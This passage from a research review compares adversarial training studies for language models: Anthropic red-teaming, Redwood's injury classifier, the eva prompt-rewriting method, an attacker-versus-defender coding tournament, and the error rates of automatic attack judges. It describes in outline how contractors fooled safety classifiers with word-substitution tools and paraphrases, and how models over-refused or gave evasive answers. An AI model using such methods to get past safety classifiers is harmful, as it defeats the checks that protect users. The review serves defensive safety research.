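Training on the new data raised the classifier's score by 20 points on the same kind of test and slightly lowered it on the other three. There was no control group of people chatting normally with the same chatbots, so some of the gain may have come from training on chatbot conversations, whether or not they were adversarial. With the better classifier, the main chatbot's share of acceptable replies under attack rose from 55% to 94.4%. People found it about as engaging as before, which is a useful check because needless changes of subject would make a chatbot tiresome.

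In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had workers attack Anthropic models and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two responses, using their own idea of harm. They trained reward models on the preference labels from attacks on a model with 52 billion parameters. They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning and for rejection sampling, in which the model generates 16 responses and shows only the two that the reward model scores as least harmful.

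The 324 workers attacked randomly assigned protected and unprotected models without knowing which they had, which avoids the problem of attacks changing between rounds. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning seemed to get harder to attack as they got bigger, but only when scored by the reward model used to train them. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The comparison also lacks a model trained on ordinary prompts alone and a measure of ordinary helpfulness, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from evasion.

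According to a companion paper on the same models, Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the workers chose the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in attacks, so the attack conversations kept getting worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise having workers choose the better response. Some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness may therefore come from the collection procedure and not from the difficulty of the prompts.

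*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes repeated rounds more like those of Adversarial NLI. The researchers attacked their model before the second and third rounds of training and added the results to their safety prompts. They sorted the successful attacks into four types and attributed three of them to the model's tendency to follow instructions. Because that tendency also makes the model useful, training against such attacks could easily make it less helpful.

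### Attacking the old and new models side by side

The best-controlled rounds with human writers come from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a language model to continue stories without injuring any character. The model wrote the next sentence, and a separate classifier rejected sentences that seemed to describe an injury. Contractors looked for descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and other people labelled the results.

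Contractors first wrote adversarial examples unaided, then GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Each classifier in the comparison trained on 166,210 examples, with adversarial examples replacing some ordinary ones. Adversarial examples made up 11% of the final classifier's training data.

Contractors then attacked the original and retrained classifiers. In the main test, where contractors used the tool, the researchers assigned a classifier at random each day and didn't tell them which it was. Most of the older projects lacked this comparison.

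| | Original classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per successful attack, without it | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining made the classifier about twice as hard to fool and left its performance on ordinary examples unchanged. It had only two misses on those examples before retraining, so it had little room to improve. The false alarms are more informative, because they didn't increase, whereas they had for Dinan and colleagues. One likely reason is that only about a third of the adversarial training examples described injuries, so the classifier was also trained on many harmless examples that resembled attacks.

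Four months later, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022) gave a less favourable account. The researchers suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier recognizing the attacks' style. Contractors had reused simple tactics, and the researchers had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. One researcher later needed only about 40 minutes to find a blatant injury that the final classifier accepted. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the adversarial examples, so a larger model might have gained more.

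### When a program helps write the attacks

The word-suggestion tool cut the time per successful attack by 35% against the original classifier and 41% against the final one. Faster collection doesn't guarantee better training data, however. Bartolo and colleagues' suggestions helped question writers fool the model more often but didn't raise scores on outside datasets. Sinha and colleagues' synthetic attacks did improve results, though on other adversarial tests.

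GPT-3's paraphrases show the risk of searching for failures automatically without checking them. GPT-3 reworded each human attack until the classifier had accepted five to ten versions. People then labelled these paraphrases, and only 21% of those in the training set described an injury. Rewording had often removed the injury, and the classifier was more likely to accept those versions. If the researchers had assumed that every paraphrase kept its original label, nearly four fifths of the new training labels would have been wrong.

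### How eva writes prompts for its own policy

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* automates the whole loop for general helpfulness. Its method, called eva, starts with 10,000 prompts, most of them written by people. The policy is a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In the version that trains in separate rounds, each round goes as follows:

1. Respond. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
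2. Score. A reward model scores the responses. A prompt's value is the gap between its best and worst response:

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_y r(x, y) - \min_y r(x, y)$$

3. Select. The system samples prompts in proportion to this gap. If one prompt's responses score from 0.2 to 0.9 and another's from 0.4 to 0.5, the first is seven times as likely to be picked.
4. Rewrite. A language model writes variations of the selected prompts, making some more demanding and moving others to new subjects.
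5. Train. The policy answers the new prompts, and the best and worst responses to each become a preference pair for training.
6. Repeat with the updated policy.

This selects prompts for inconsistent responses more than for bad ones. If every response to a prompt is equally bad, the gap between them is zero and the prompt is never picked.

This study is the most informative one for general helpfulness because the researchers tested several alternatives. The policy in the table first had one round of direct preference optimization (DPO) on human prompts, and the rows differ in what it trained on next. Arena-Hard has 500 challenging prompts based on real user queries, and AlpacaEval tests general instruction following. Both scores are win rates in per cent, and the AlpacaEval score is corrected for length.

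| Second round of training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Old prompts sampled by gap, not rewritten | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen uniformly | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Rewritten prompts, favouring low average scores | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Rewritten prompts, favouring wide gaps (eva) | 60.1 | 55.4 |

On Arena-Hard, eva gained 8.5 points, but rewriting prompts without targeting gained 5.9, so targeting added 2.6 points, some of which could be chance on a test with 500 prompts. Favouring prompts with low average scores did no better than choosing uniformly. Oddly, selecting by the variance of the scores, which measures nearly the same thing as the gap, gave only 54.8, so luck or small changes in the procedure may affect the results a lot.

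The comparison with new human prompts depends on the training method. These are the gains on Arena-Hard from the second round, in points:

| Training method | New human prompts | eva |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +8.2 | +8.5 |
| SPPO | +2.0 | +3.2 |
| SimPO | +2.3 | +8.4 |
| ORPO | +2.4 | +5.5 |

eva also kept improving over further rounds, and neither longer training on the same prompts nor adding new ones without selection matched it. The experiments didn't cover safety, and the researchers treated the reward model as always right.

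### Ten teams in a tournament

In *Adversarial Arena* (2026), Goyal, Sahai and colleagues at Amazon describe a competition in which programs wrote both the prompts and the responses. Five university teams built attackers and five built defenders around an 8-billion-parameter coding model. The attackers tried to obtain insecure code or help with cyberattacks. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, and the teams could improve their systems between tournaments. An attack succeeded if a program found a vulnerability in the code or, failing that, if at least two of three human experts judged that the model had complied with a malicious request.

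The scoring discouraged defenders from refusing everything. A defender's success rate $S$ and its usefulness on harmless tasks $U$, both in per cent, gave a score of

$$S \times \left(\frac{U}{100}\right)^4$$

A defender that stopped every attack but lost 10% of its usefulness would score 65.6, less than one that stopped 70% of attacks and lost nothing. Developers could copy this scoring rule, because it penalizes over-refusal while the attacks are still going on.

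Goyal and colleagues then trained an outside model, Mistral-7B, on conversations from the tournaments. The share of secure code on one test rose from 72.6% to 86.0%, and refusals of malicious requests on another rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. They didn't train a comparison model on ordinary coding conversations. These results also don't include Mistral's usefulness after training, which matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the second test. They trained on good responses instead of preference labels and pooled all four tournaments, so the results don't show the value of further rounds.

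### How often is an apparent success real?

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under an automated attack. One of the researchers also labelled every response and counted 48 successful attacks. Readers can calculate from the paper's figures how often four of the judges were wrong about the responses they flagged as successes and about the rest.

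| Judge | Responses flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 40% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 31% | 0.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 18% | 2.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 78% | 3.6% |

Every judge was far less reliable about the attacks it counted as successes, which are the ones a developer would select for training. For one of the models, OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 responses, 32 of which appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A developer who relied on it could end up training the model not to refuse. The human labels come from one person, and some of the mistakes are disagreements about what counts as harm. A language model given written criteria and asked a yes-or-no question agreed best with the human.

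People also disagree about which attacks succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks again. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 for ratings from 0 to 4 and at most 0.55 for yes-or-no ratings. In 3,900 conversations from the Amazon tournament, the three experts split two to one on 62% of the successful attacks and 21% of the failed ones.

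### The seven predictions

| Prediction | Safety | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest gains on prompts made the same way | Supported | Untested |
| 2. Losses on ordinary prompts unless mixed in | Supported | Contradicted by eva |
| 3. Successful attacks alone worse than all attempts | Untested | Untested |
| 4. Prompts partly useful for later policies | Partly supported | Untested |
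| 5. Prompt types narrow | Supported, but without a control group | Untested |
| 6. Judge errors accumulate | Partly supported | Untested |
| 7. Any advantage appears late | Untested | Contradicted by eva |

The safety results of Xu and colleagues and of Ziegler and colleagues both fit the first prediction, although they concern classifiers that guard a language model, not the model itself. The results for eva seem to fit it too, since scores rose far more on the challenging prompts of Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. But new human prompts produced the same pattern, so scores may just be easier to raise on Arena-Hard.

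The best safety evidence for the second prediction is still Gupta and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, where mixing in harmless prompts reduced over-refusal. Better evidence is scarce because few researchers measure usefulness. Wan and colleagues found that only three of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed did so. For general helpfulness, eva's second round used only rewritten prompts, and scores rose slightly on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Starting again with the original and rewritten prompts together gave no better result. eva may avoid the problem because it picks prompts that the policy sometimes answers well and rewrites them to cover new subjects.

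None of these studies included the comparison needed to test the third prediction. The Amazon results do show that failed attacks can be useful, because the researchers had removed the conversations in which the defender failed in the relevant way. eva did poorly with low-scoring prompts, which fits the reasoning behind the prediction, but it was choosing prompts to rewrite rather than attacks to keep.

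Attack data does seem to remain useful beyond the model it targeted. The labels that Ganguli and colleagues collected against their largest model also helped protect much smaller ones. Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in those classifiers. Neither result shows that old attacks help a new policy more than ordinary prompts would.

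Attackers often narrowed their methods. About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template that asked for insults beginning with a given letter. In the Amazon tournaments, attackers increasingly concentrated on insecure code because it was easier to obtain than malicious help. A bonus for variety didn't prevent this, probably because it rewarded different wording rather than different kinds of attack. eva's prompts shifted towards mathematics and programming, but a shift in subject isn't necessarily a loss of variety. None of these projects compared the variety of its prompts with that of prompts written by people or programs that had no model to attack.

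The four judges' results support the claim that judge errors are more common among selected examples. There is weaker evidence that the problem grows as the policy improves. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors wrote more borderline injuries when they faced the more robust classifiers, which makes wrong labels more likely, but nobody measured a judge's error rate round by round.

The timing prediction failed for eva, which in its first round matched or beat new human prompts on Arena-Hard with all four training methods. But targeting may still help most once ordinary data has stopped helping, as the 20-round experiment suggested. eva's lead was small with DPO, where new human prompts still helped a lot, and largest with SimPO and ORPO, where they helped little. SPPO fits this pattern poorly, since human prompts also helped little there but eva led by only 1.2 points. If this pattern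 is real, a developer could decide when to start targeting weaknesses by checking whether more ordinary prompts still improve the policy, instead of counting rounds.
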